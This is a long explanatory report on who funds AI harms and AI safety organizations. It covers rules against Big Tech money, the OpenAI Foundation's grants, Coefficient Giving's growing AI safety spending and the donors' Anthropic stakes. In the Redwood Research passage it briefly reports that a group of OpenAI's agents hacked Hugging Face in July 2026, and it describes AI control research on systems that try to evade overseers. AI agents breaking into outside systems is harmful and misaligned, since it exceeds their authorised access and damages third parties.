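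It is unclear whether AJL earned anything from this, because none of the three accounts mentions a fee. Any payment could have gone to AJL, to Buolamwini for the advertisements or to ORCAA for the audit. Procter & Gamble makes consumer goods, so a fee would not have been Big Tech money. Buolamwini still had a possible conflict of interest, because she was advising on an audit of an Olay product while appearing in advertisements for the brand. In the audit's favor, Olay published the report, including the finding about darker skin.

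## Refusing money from technology companies

AI harms organizations investigate technology companies, and some refuse those companies' money. The AI Now Institute has a published rule against accepting it. DAIR calls itself independent of Big Tech, but neither it nor AJL seems to have a written rule.

### What each organization has said

The AI Now Institute says it "does not accept funding from corporate donors, including the tech industry", a policy it dates to mid-2022. Elsewhere on its website, it says it does not "currently" take corporate money, which leaves it free to change the policy. Its money comes from foundations, which mostly don't earmark it for particular projects.

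In its launch release, DAIR promised research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence", but that aim doesn't commit it to turning down gifts. On its funding page, DAIR invites anyone considering a larger donation to get in touch, without excluding companies. No company appears among its known funders, so the institute may follow AI Now's practice without having written it down.

The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns for "equitable and accountable AI" but does not appear to have publicly opposed taking money from companies. Its partnership with Olay suggests it doesn't avoid companies altogether.

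Another option is to judge each donor separately, as Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology, does. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) requires donors to support its values of independence, integrity and equity. The institute refuses anonymous gifts but respects donors' wishes to stay anonymous to the public. It also publishes its tax returns, audited accounts and a list of donations over $10,000, so outsiders can check much of the funding it has accepted.

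In May 2021, three groups that support underrepresented AI researchers, Black in AI, Queer in AI, and Widening NLP (2021), ended their sponsorship by Google. They condemned the company for dismissing Gebru, her Ethical AI co-lead Margaret Mitchell, and April Christina Curley, whose dismissal they considered a setback for recruiting Black engineers. They said Google had set a dangerous precedent for what research and advocacy it would permit.

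This refusal was narrower than AI Now's because it applied only to Google, and only until Google dealt with the harm it had done. The groups also offered to meet Google's leaders. Gebru had co-founded Black in AI, so that group had a personal reason to act as well as a principled one. The statement doesn't give the value of the sponsorship, so it is hard to judge how much money the groups gave up.

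### The argument for refusal

Critics of funding from technology companies often compare it with tobacco industry funding. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) sets out the comparison in detail. It is named after Project Whitecoat, in which the tobacco industry covertly recruited scientists who might testify against regulation.

A nonprofit that relies on a company's money can lose it by offending the company. Imperial Tobacco used to fund an annual conference at the University of Toronto's law faculty, but withheld the money after law students there helped bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor.

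Companies rarely need to go that far, because people who know who funds their salaries may drop a critical project or soften its conclusions on their own. Abdalla and Abdalla suspect something like this at the Vector Institute, a Toronto research center that gets about a third of its funding from industry. They say the institute has kept largely quiet about ethical issues involving its funders, but concede that the money may not be the reason. Self-censorship is difficult to prove because it often leaves no report to examine.

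Money also affects which questions researchers ask. The tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research spent hundreds of millions of dollars on outside scientists, and much of their work was good. But most of the money went to subjects unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. In AI, Abdalla and Abdalla cite a workshop organized by Google researchers that treated privacy mainly as protecting data from attackers and paid less attention to it as a human right. In BloombergQuint's *Timnit Gebru’s New Research Group Wants to Free AI*, Gebru says more broadly that the two main motives for funding AI research are corporate profit and killing people more efficiently.

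Companies have more control over their own employees than over grantees. In Brown's *Ex-Google researcher*, Gebru argues that paying for expensive research gives companies the power to censor or impede unfavorable results. Leaked documents show that Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and required them to consult its policy and public relations teams on some subjects. Abdalla and Abdalla suggest that company grants to universities may go through similar clearance, but they have no direct evidence.

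The last part of the argument is that even if a donor has no effect on a report, the people it criticizes can use the funding to dismiss it. Google did this to the Campaign for Accountability, a nonprofit that had criticized it, by pointing out that Oracle was one of the group's funders. AJL would face the same attack if it accepted money from a company that sells facial recognition. Its finding that Amazon's software misclassified darker-skinned women would have been less persuasive if Microsoft had paid for the study.

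Organizations that refuse money from technology companies lose income and may also lose access to the companies' systems. Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that critical research is almost impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets. They would prefer laws that force companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

Organizations that refuse money from technology companies still depend on other donors. DAIR would be in trouble if the Ford Foundation stopped funding it, but the foundation doesn't sell the products DAIR studies, so it has less to gain from a favorable report than a technology company would.

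### How many academics take company money

Abdalla and Abdalla also measured how common company funding was among computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. They searched the published CVs and websites of the tenure-track research professors for awards or grants from any of 14 companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

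The table gives the results for direct funding at any point in a professor's career. The last two columns differ because many professors did not publish enough information about their funding.

| Group | Professors | Funding known | Funded by a listed company | Share of known | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 267 | 149 | 77 | 52% | 29% |
| AI | 135 | 83 | 48 | 58% | 36% |
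| AI ethics | 49 | 33 | 19 | 58% | 39% |

The study's best-known figure, that 58% of AI ethics professors took company money, leaves out 16 whose funding is unknown. The true share could be as low as 39%, if none of the 16 took company money, or as high as 71%, if all of them did.

The share is also 58% for AI professors in general, so companies were probably funding AI research as a whole. There is little sign that they singled out ethicists. Abdalla and Abdalla included the wider group because they recognized that the industry's general interest in AI could explain much of the funding.

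A broader measure adds doctoral and postdoctoral funding and any past work for a listed company. By that measure, 32 of the 33 AI ethics professors with known histories (97%) had a financial tie. But even a single internship decades ago counts, so this figure is much weaker evidence of a conflict of interest.

The study also found that ten of 17 commentary articles on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had at least one author with a past or present tie to a listed company. It reported that Google sponsored FAccT, a leading conference on fairness and accountability in computing, in each of its first three years.

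These numbers measure only how common the funding was. Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether company-funded professors reached different conclusions from the others. For evidence of influence, they rely on studies of tobacco and medicine and on individual incidents in technology. They acknowledge that they can't prove companies intended to influence anyone, that four elite universities don't represent all of academia, and that the comparison with tobacco is imperfect. For example, the harm from a recommendation algorithm is harder to establish than a death from lung cancer.

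The findings are also more than six years old and concern professors, most of whom have a university salary. DAIR and AJL pay their staff from grants, so a large company gift would probably put more pressure on them than on a tenured academic.

Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough. They favor what medical ethicists call sequestration, which means ending or severely limiting financial ties between an industry and the professionals who study it. AI Now's rule is an example, although AI Now adopted it for itself and their study mainly addressed universities.

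### Accepting company money with safeguards

Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that brings together technology companies, civil society groups and academics, takes company money and tries to limit the influence that comes with it. It started with multi-year grants from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and its AI lab DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance*, every member company still contributes annually, and philanthropic institutions also provide funding.

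PAI treats its main corporate funding as general operating support and does not let companies earmark it. It says this is to prevent "undue influence on PAI's agenda or on particular programs". The bylaws require equal numbers of board members from companies and nonprofits. The board approves PAI's overall strategy but does not decide the content of individual projects, so that PAI can publish recommendations that would cost its founders money.

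PAI justifies taking the money on the grounds that its partners contribute to a mission in the public interest and none of them can dictate the results. There is probably also a practical reason, since an organization that wants companies to adopt better practices needs them to take part, and companies that fund it may be more willing to do so.

The ban on earmarking makes it harder for a company to buy a particular project, but it does less to reduce dependence, because a company can still stop its annual contribution. Companies also hold half the board seats, so if decisions require a majority, they can block a strategy by voting together.

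Some members have been disappointed with the results. Abdalla and Abdalla quote a complaint that no nonprofit "has any power in this partnership" and that respected institutions' membership mainly lends the companies legitimacy. Access Now, a human rights organization, left after finding no sign that PAI had changed its member companies' attitudes. These objections concern PAI's influence on companies rather than bias in research, and PAI's safeguards could work as intended without persuading a company to change a product.

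Drawing on his time running the business side of ProPublica, Tofel (2026) argues in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* against nonprofit newsrooms vetting donors at all. If a newsroom bans some donors, he argues, readers may doubt that it can cover those donors fairly and may take its acceptance of others as an endorsement. He adds that nearly all major donors got their money from a successful corporation anyway.

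The argument fits newsrooms better than AI harms organizations. A newspaper covers many subjects and tries to be impartial among them. AI Now openly exists to hold one industry accountable, so readers would learn little new from a ban on that industry's money.

### Indirect technology money

A rule against accepting company gifts does not settle some harder cases. In those cases, it helps to ask who can cut off the money and whether they would gain from milder criticism of the largest technology companies.

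Mitch Kapor's fortune began with Lotus, and Pierre Omidyar, the founder of the Omidyar Network, made his from the online marketplace eBay. Neither company is on Abdalla and Abdalla's list of Big Tech companies. Both fortunes came from technology, but Google or Amazon can't withdraw grants made from them. A conflict could still arise if a donor had large current investments in the companies a grantee studies.

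Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, is a less clear case. Abdalla and Abdalla include his private foundation's funding of AI ethics among their examples of company influence, even though the foundation is legally separate from Google. Someone who has left a company may still own its shares and sympathize with its views. It is similarly unclear whether funding from Dustin Moskovitz, who made his fortune at Facebook, should count as company influence.

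Mozilla has long earned most of its income from Big Tech, because Google pays to be the default search engine in the Firefox browser. Google doesn't choose the fellows Mozilla funds, such as Deborah Raji, whose fellowship supported her work on AJL's bounty project. But Google could shrink the whole fellowship program by ending the contract, so Mozilla has more reason than the Ford Foundation to avoid a serious quarrel with Google.

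Even the old foundations have some money in technology companies, because large endowments usually hold shares in many industries. Suppose a foundation with Ford's $16 billion kept 10% of it in the largest technology companies, and a new law cut the value of those shares by 5%. The foundation would lose $80 million, or 0.5% of its assets. It would have a slight financial interest in weaker regulation, but no company could use the shares to punish a grantee. A nonprofit that refused grants from every foundation with such shares could apply to almost no large foundations.

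### Gebru's objection to big philanthropy

Gebru has argued that refusing company gifts is not enough. In a 2021 article for The Guardian, quoted in Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR*, she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her "are also the leaders who control big philanthropy" and that they control the government's agenda for AI research. If she is right, a researcher who leaves Google and applies to a foundation may find the same people deciding on the grant.

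This is an overstatement for DAIR's funders, because most of their money came from outside technology. Her argument applies better to AI existential-risk funding, most of which comes from technology fortunes. It could also become more relevant to AI harms organizations if new AI wealth overtakes the older endowments.

Gebru proposed a system of checks and balances and dedicated government funding for independent AI research. But public funding can also involve companies. Amazon co-sponsored a $20 million program on fairness in AI with the National Science Foundation, the main US government funder of basic research. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's chief advisor, criticized that partnership for giving Amazon a role in defining fairness, according to Biometric Update's *Big tech control over AI research*. She was also concerned about company-sponsored PhD programs and company offices on campus.

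Gebru would not welcome all government money either. She told Scientific American in 2026 that the incentives of science must be separated from the military as well as from corporations. In her earlier interview with Communications of the ACM, she said DAIR did not want to start "catering to a specific group of funders". That would be a reason to diversify even if none of its foundations' money came from technology.

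### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation is legally a charity, but it has unusually close ties to a technology company. It shares all but one of its board members with OpenAI's business, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026). Its 26% stake in the business makes up most of its roughly $130 billion in assets. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, sees this as a strength because the foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds.

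The foundation's grants are much closer to Big Tech money than Kapor's are, because nearly the same people run the foundation and the company, and the foundation's wealth depends on the value of the company's shares. AI Now's rule refers to "corporate donors", which could be read to include or exclude the foundation, but the purpose of the rule suggests refusing the foundation's grants.

The foundation is a public charity, so it does not have to follow the 5% payout rule. A private foundation with $130 billion would have to spend about $6.4 billion a year, which is 5% of what remains after the 1.5% deduction for cash on hand. If most of its wealth were in one company's shares, it might have trouble raising that much.

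The OpenAI Foundation's community grants are far smaller. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports $40.5 million in grants to 208 organizations in December 2025, followed by another $9.5 million. Its *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces a further $50 million to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. The average grant rose from about $195,000 in the December round to about $307,000 in the October round.

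The grants are unrestricted, and the 2026 recipients can use any company's AI products or none. These terms are generous for a small nonprofit, and they weaken the suspicion that OpenAI is simply buying customers. The recipients include Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which is testing AI for client intake and translation, and the Nashville Jazz Workshop, which plans to make its concert archive searchable.

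The selection process still favors organizations interested in using AI. The Three Rivers Young People's Orchestras in Pittsburgh received $90,000, or 10% of its annual budget, after mentioning in its application that it already used ChatGPT. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that outside advisers reviewed applications for that round and OpenAI's board made the final decisions. Applicants needed an annual budget of $500,000 to $10 million, a range that probably includes DAIR's. But the fund's priorities in 2026 were community services, the arts and local journalism, which left little room for research on the harms of AI.

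Two weeks after the 2026 awards, the foundation announced a partnership with the Rockefeller Foundation, one of DAIR's first funders. Their $50 million program, Cities Deliver, will support nonprofits that help city governments use AI. Rockefeller says grants will range from $500,000 to $2 million. The program builds on a 2023 meeting that Rockefeller and OpenAI organized for more than 40 civic leaders. Rockefeller later supported projects in three cities, including a flood-alert system in Rio de Janeiro.

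The partnership gives Rockefeller a working relationship with a company that AI harms organizations criticize, though it doesn't turn Rockefeller's other grants into Big Tech money. Rockefeller's known grants to DAIR and AJL predate the 2023 meeting, and neither group appears to have received another since. That is weak evidence that Rockefeller's views changed, because foundations often give a group only one grant. A joint program is also awkward for a nonprofit with a rule like AI Now's, since one award could contain money from both foundations.

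### Criticism and acceptance of OpenAI's grants

More than 60 organizations have joined Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition formed to protect OpenAI's charitable assets as the company restructured. Their main complaint is about the independence of OpenAI's foundation. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" however much it spent. Don Howard of the James Irvine Foundation called its first grants embarrassingly small for a donor with OpenAI's resources.

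A smaller program is closer to the work of AI harms organizations. In late 2025, OpenAI offered $2 million for research on AI and mental health while facing lawsuits that blamed ChatGPT for suicides and delusions. Some critics called this "grantwashing", arguing that small grants would give researchers a conflict of interest and discourage independent study of the harms. The tobacco comparison raises the same concern about topics and credibility, and here the research could be relevant to lawsuits against the donor.

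OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several nonprofit critics, including the San Francisco Foundation, as part of its legal fight with Elon Musk. It asked for internal communications about their organizing and funding and looked for links to Musk. Members of the coalition saw this as intimidation. The subpoenas may make nonprofits hesitate to criticize OpenAI whether or not they take its money, although they were unrelated to grant conditions.

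One member of the coalition, a network of faith and community groups called PICO California, did accept $450,000 in general support. Its director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, said that the grant carried no advocacy restrictions beyond the standard ones for charities and that PICO would stay active in the coalition. This is some evidence against the claim that company money silences critics. But McKellar spoke soon after the award, and the pressure to hold back criticism is probably greater when a grant comes up for renewal.

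Tofel warns newsrooms not to count on technology companies renewing their funding, noting that Facebook and Google both cut back their support for news after years of giving. He estimates that OpenAI has distributed $25 million in cash to US newsrooms, far more than Google or Microsoft. He recommends that recipients disclose the money, even when it reaches them through an intermediary, and spend more on reporting about AI companies. He is less worried about gifts from people who have grown rich from AI, because there will be many such donors with different motives.

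Companies also offer help other than cash. Varela's *AI Industry Philanthropy and the Future of Nonprofit Independence* describes Anthropic's Claude Corps as a $150 million program of trained fellows, grants and AI tools for nonprofits. An organization that rebuilds its daily work around one company's software and staff may find it harder to end the relationship than one that accepts an unrestricted grant.

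No nonprofit appears to have publicly turned down an OpenAI Foundation grant. More than 3,000 applied in the first round, and about 7% received one. Those that object most strongly to the money probably never applied, and not applying leaves no public record.

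## Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and the other AI safety funders

Coefficient Giving is the largest source of AI existential-risk funding, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a 2023 survey updated in January 2025, put his wealth at more than $12 billion.

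The grantmaker grew out of a partnership between the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) dates its launch to 2011, when it was called GiveWell Labs, while Fortune (2025) dates Open Philanthropy to 2017. Its AI safety grants began in 2015, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*.

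At first there were few people to fund. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, recalls in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that the early money went mainly to training programs and new research centers. A $250,000 grant in 2019 went to a student side project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), which trains AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

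### How Coefficient chooses causes

Coefficient Giving compares causes on three criteria before it looks for organizations to fund (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Importance is how many individuals a problem affects and how deeply. Neglectedness is how little philanthropic money the problem already attracts, since a dollar usually goes further where there is less. Tractability is how much progress additional funding could produce.

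Lead poisoning, another cause Coefficient funds, scores well on all three criteria. It kills around a million people a year. Before Coefficient and other donors started a fund for it in 2024, philanthropists spent only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1% of the funding for tuberculosis or malaria. There was also evidence that action worked. In Bangladesh, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after researchers found lead in turmeric and the food safety authority responded.

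Nobody can measure a fall in the risk of an AI catastrophe that way, so Coefficient relies on intermediate goals and its staff's judgment of which grants look best. Its case for funding AI work rests mostly on importance. Berger, who spent most of his time at the organization on global health, was skeptical at first. He told Smith that the probability had seemed low but the possible outcome was large enough to deserve attention. A grantmaker who thought the probability much lower could apply the same three criteria and fund none of this work.

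A cause should become less attractive to a funder as other donors arrive, because it is less neglected. Berger says Coefficient doesn't spend more on protecting American democracy because that cause is less neglected. But in AI, Coefficient is expanding just as it expects other donors to arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, argues that very powerful AI may be only a few years away, and that money nonprofits receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years because they need time to hire and plan.

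### The change of name

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025, mainly to attract other donors. The old name had also led some people to confuse it with OpenAI or the Open Society Foundations. Coefficient turned its program areas into funds that outsiders could support and invited anyone looking to give more than $250,000 a year to get in touch. It still chooses the causes, but donors can now choose among the funds, so the balance between causes may shift from what its staff would have picked.

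The new donors have changed AI safety funding less than global health funding. Coefficient directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, with over $200 million coming from donors other than Good Ventures and up to about 80% of the total from Good Ventures. Coefficient's global health and wellbeing work has attracted over $300 million from outside donors in recent years, according to its statement in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is the primary funder of Transformer, an AI news publication. The AI safety money therefore probably still comes overwhelmingly from Moskovitz and Tuna.

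Coefficient Giving had appealed for more donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), a month before its name change. According to Transformer, the organization admitted to holding "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic money and asked others to correct its blind spots.

### AI safety spending since 2017

Published totals for the same year differ by a factor of two or more because they count different grants.

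| Year | Amount | Grants covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $46 million | Work on risks from advanced AI |
| 2024 | $46 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | $157 million | Technical AI safety only |
| 2025 | $351 million | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| 2025 | About $400 million | Public grants from the AI fund and a general catastrophic-risk fund |
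| 2026 (expected) | Over $1 billion | Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The 2023 figure is from *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. The overview also gives a total of $336 million since 2017, or 12% of everything Open Philanthropy had donated, and leaves out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. The two technical-only figures are from Berger's letter, and the one for 2024 matches the overview's 2023 figure only by coincidence. The broader series of $168 million, $351 million and $1 billion is from Coefficient's September 2026 announcement. "Fieldbuilding" means recruiting and training people.

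A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders arrived at the $400 million by adding up 226 grants in Coefficient's public database. This is $49 million more than Coefficient's own total for 2025, even though the database omits some grants. The difference may come from the general catastrophic-risk fund, which can pay for work unrelated to AI, or from AI policy grants, which Coefficient doesn't mention in describing its own total.

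The count of 226 grants is less reliable than the amount and is probably too low, because one entry can cover several grants. In his letter, Berger reports more than 200 grants for technical AI safety alone, which would leave fewer than 26 for everything else.

Going from $46 million in 2023 to $400 million in 2025 looks like almost ninefold growth. It can be split into three steps:

- From $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024, a factor of 3.7. This mixes real growth with a wider definition, and the published totals don't separate them.
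- From $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, a factor of 2.1. Coefficient uses the same description for both years, so this is growth.
- From $351 million to $400 million, a factor of 1.1. Both figures are for 2025, so this is entirely a difference in what they count.

Unless spending on AI safety fell in 2024, it therefore at least doubled in two years, and it may have grown much more. The starting figure is also uncertain because the overview counts the full value of a multi-year grant in the year it was awarded.

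### The $1 billion expected in 2026

The $1 billion figure comes from Coefficient's own forecast. In September 2026 it said it was on track to commit more than that during the year, having committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in all of 2025. Berger's figures for all causes are consistent with the forecast. He told Smith that the organization had already spent more than twice as much as in 2025, and Smith reported that it would give away about $2 billion in 2026. AI safety would be about half of that, up from roughly a third in 2025.

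In March, Berger wrote that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because he would rather start organizations that could grow later than quickly enlarge existing grants.

A commitment is an award, and many of the 2026 awards last several years. If the average term were two and a half years, $1 billion of awards would pay for about $400 million of work each year. Nonprofits will also take time to spend the money because they first have to hire people.

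Moskovitz and Tuna could not give at this pace indefinitely. A fortune of $12 billion would last about six years at $2 billion a year if it earned nothing and nobody else contributed. This fits their plan to spend the fortune down, but grantees will eventually need other donors.

### Some of the largest grants

The table shows seven large awards. A dash marks a detail that is unclear.

| Recipient | Date of award | Amount | Term | Per year |
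|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | 3 years | $10 million |
| CSET | January 2019 | $55 million | 5 years | $11 million |
| CSET | August 2021 | $38.9 million | 3 years | $13 million |
| Redwood Research | November 2025 | $36 million | – | – |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Over $70 million | 2 years | Over $35 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | $68 million | 3 years | $22.7 million |
| Resolution | 2026 | $160 million | – | – |

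The OpenAI grant was general support for what was then a nonprofit research lab. Karnofsky sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune, and this gave Open Philanthropy a say in how the lab was run. It's hard to tell what difference this made. One participant in the online discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* points out that it is difficult to prove what any one board member changed. Another recalls that Sam Altman, an OpenAI co-founder, offered the seat as a friendly invitation rather than as a condition of the grant.

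Open Philanthropy paid to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises US policymakers. It explained its reasons in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more and more decisions about AI, and it thought national security officials tended to equate technological superiority with safety. It feared that racing for superiority would make accidents and arms races more likely, and wanted officials to have advisers who took those dangers seriously.

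Open Philanthropy also listed reasons the grant might fail. So little was known about advanced AI that useful advice might be impossible. By drawing attention to the subject, CSET might prompt regulation too early, which Open Philanthropy thought could do harm. Much depended on the founding director, Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency. Open Philanthropy said it would have to reconsider its support if he left.

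CSET received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million that August, according to Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The three awards total $101.9 million. CSET reports a similar total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, but says its latest agreement added $42 million, about $3 million more than Good Ventures lists. By then it had more than 50 full-time staff and had produced more than 120 reports. If the overview's $336 million includes the CSET and OpenAI grants, the two recipients received almost 40% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in that period.

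Redwood Research is a technical lab known for its work on "AI control", which looks for ways to use an AI system safely even if it is trying to evade its overseers. Over several days in July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside groups, including Redwood, to analyze the breach. Coefficient has since approved more than $70 million over two years for Redwood to expand. It is unclear whether this includes any of the $36 million from the previous November.

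Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, will receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient says this is more than double its support for Epoch over the previous four years, so the average annual amount will rise from under $8.5 million to about $22.7 million. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity and start new work on the economics of AI.

The award to Resolution is Coefficient's largest ever for AI safety. It pays for a new organization, led by Geoffrey Irving, to do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution has no track record, so the size of the grant shows how much confidence Coefficient's staff have in Irving. The 2026 awards to just three organizations, Resolution, Redwood and Epoch, total almost $300 million, nearly 30% of the $1 billion in funding expected for the year.

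Coefficient is also deciding faster. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Tsimerman is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Good applicants wait less, but fewer people can notice a weak argument or a conflict of interest.

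### Other AI safety funders

Five other funders account for most of the remaining philanthropic money. These estimates of their AI safety grants come from the mid-2026 digest, and many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Description | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors and runs its own funds | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | Gives away Jaan Tallinn's money | $35 million | $30 million |
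| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Charity that owns 26% of OpenAI's business | $0 | $250 million |
| **Total** | | **$135 million** | **$750 million** |

By the same digest's figures, Coefficient provided about 75% of the six funders' combined total in 2025 and would provide 57% in 2026. Its share would fall even though its grants more than doubled, because Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are growing from a much smaller base.

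These two forecasts are also the least certain. The Longview forecast doubles the increase in its reported total between January and June, from $89 million to $266 million, on the assumption that the second half of the year will match the first. The OpenAI Foundation forecast is a guess based on $130 million in grants already announced and a plan to give $1 billion to all causes. The foundation's "AI resilience" program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of AI models, so some of the $250 million would not be AI existential-risk funding.

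SFF has grown little. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, it spent about $30 million on AI safety in 2023, two-thirds as much as Open Philanthropy by the overview's narrow definition. By 2025 it was spending about a tenth as much as Coefficient. SFF still matters for the range of work it supports. Tallinn, who co-founded Skype, wants to fund efforts to restrict AI through measures such as speed limits, liability laws and off-switches.

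Several smaller funders specialize in individuals and new projects. The median AI safety grant from the Long-Term Future Fund was $25,000, compared with $257,000 from Open Philanthropy. The Long-Term Future Fund is now closing after making more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Its replacement starts with about $1 million.

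The Future Fund, a large donor backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, granted an estimated $32 million for AI safety between February and August 2022. The fund ended when FTX went bankrupt that November, and recipients of many of the later grants had to return the money. FTX also owned a $500 million stake in the AI company Anthropic. The stake later sold for $884 million, according to Fortune, and the money went toward repaying FTX's customers.

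Totals for the field also depend on whether they include unusual gifts. The overview's chart excludes a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, received in 2021. Including it would add about twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety since 2017.

### Counting the same money twice

AI safety funders often give to one another, so adding up their totals overstates how much money reaches the people doing the work. Suppose a foundation gives $10 million to a smaller fund, which spends $1 million on staff and grants the other $9 million to researchers. The two funders' grants total $19 million, but researchers receive only $9 million.

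In 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $3.1 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which spent about $4.3 million on AI safety. The overview excludes Open Philanthropy's grants to the fund to avoid counting that money twice. The 2025 and 2026 totals above have no such correction, so they may count some money twice. Coefficient gives to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes grants, and a new fund called Lightcone Commons has money from both Moskovitz and Tallinn. Longview mostly recommends grants that other donors pay for, so both Longview and the donor may count them.

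Government programs can include philanthropic money. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation announced for AI safety research in 2023 and 2024.

The overlaps probably don't change which funder is largest. The Long-Term Future Fund, BlueDot and Lightcone Commons are all much smaller than Coefficient, and the table of five funders excludes them. Longview's total could be more seriously overstated.

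### The donors' investments in AI companies

Moskovitz and Tuna were among the first investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Former OpenAI employees founded the company because they worried about the direction of AI development. Moskovitz also served as a non-voting board observer. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising more than $80 billion.

The couple moved the stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling the shares, according to a New York Times article quoted by Matrice Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. The stake would now be worth billions of dollars. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who controls the shares or whether the proceeds will go to AI safety.

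Tallinn was another early investor in Anthropic. He has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. A critic replied that an investment can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to speak out against the company later. The critic also doubted that Anthropic had needed the money, since ordinary venture capitalists were already interested.

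Coefficient's closest personal tie to Anthropic is Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025. He is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, and led the development of its latest Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules for managing risk as its models become more capable.

Anthropic's staff could become much larger donors than the company's early investors. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and the company has pledged 5% of its shares, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Transformer estimated that the co-founders' pledges were worth $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation. The pledges have no named recipients, and much of the money may go to other causes.

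Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, links the next large increase in funding to the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI. The main projection, by Berger, is about $40 billion a year across all causes, based on an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets, with donors spending about 10% a year. Even 5% of that would give AI safety $2 billion a year, twice what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

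### Conflict-of-interest criticism and the reply

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The charge is plausible on its face, because a pause would cost Anthropic a great deal of money and Coefficient's main donors had a large stake in the company.

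Berger denies that Coefficient is a vehicle for Anthropic. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", he told Smith, adding that it did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. Moskovitz has distanced himself further, telling The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down.

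A rejected application is weak evidence of bias. Coefficient says it turns down many proposals, including good ones, and a grantmaker who didn't care about Anthropic's share price could still doubt that public campaigns for a pause would work. Moving the stake to a nonprofit also removed the most direct financial motive. But there is still a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, because the nonprofit has more to give away if the shares rise. If it supports the same causes as Coefficient, a setback for Anthropic could mean less money for AI safety.

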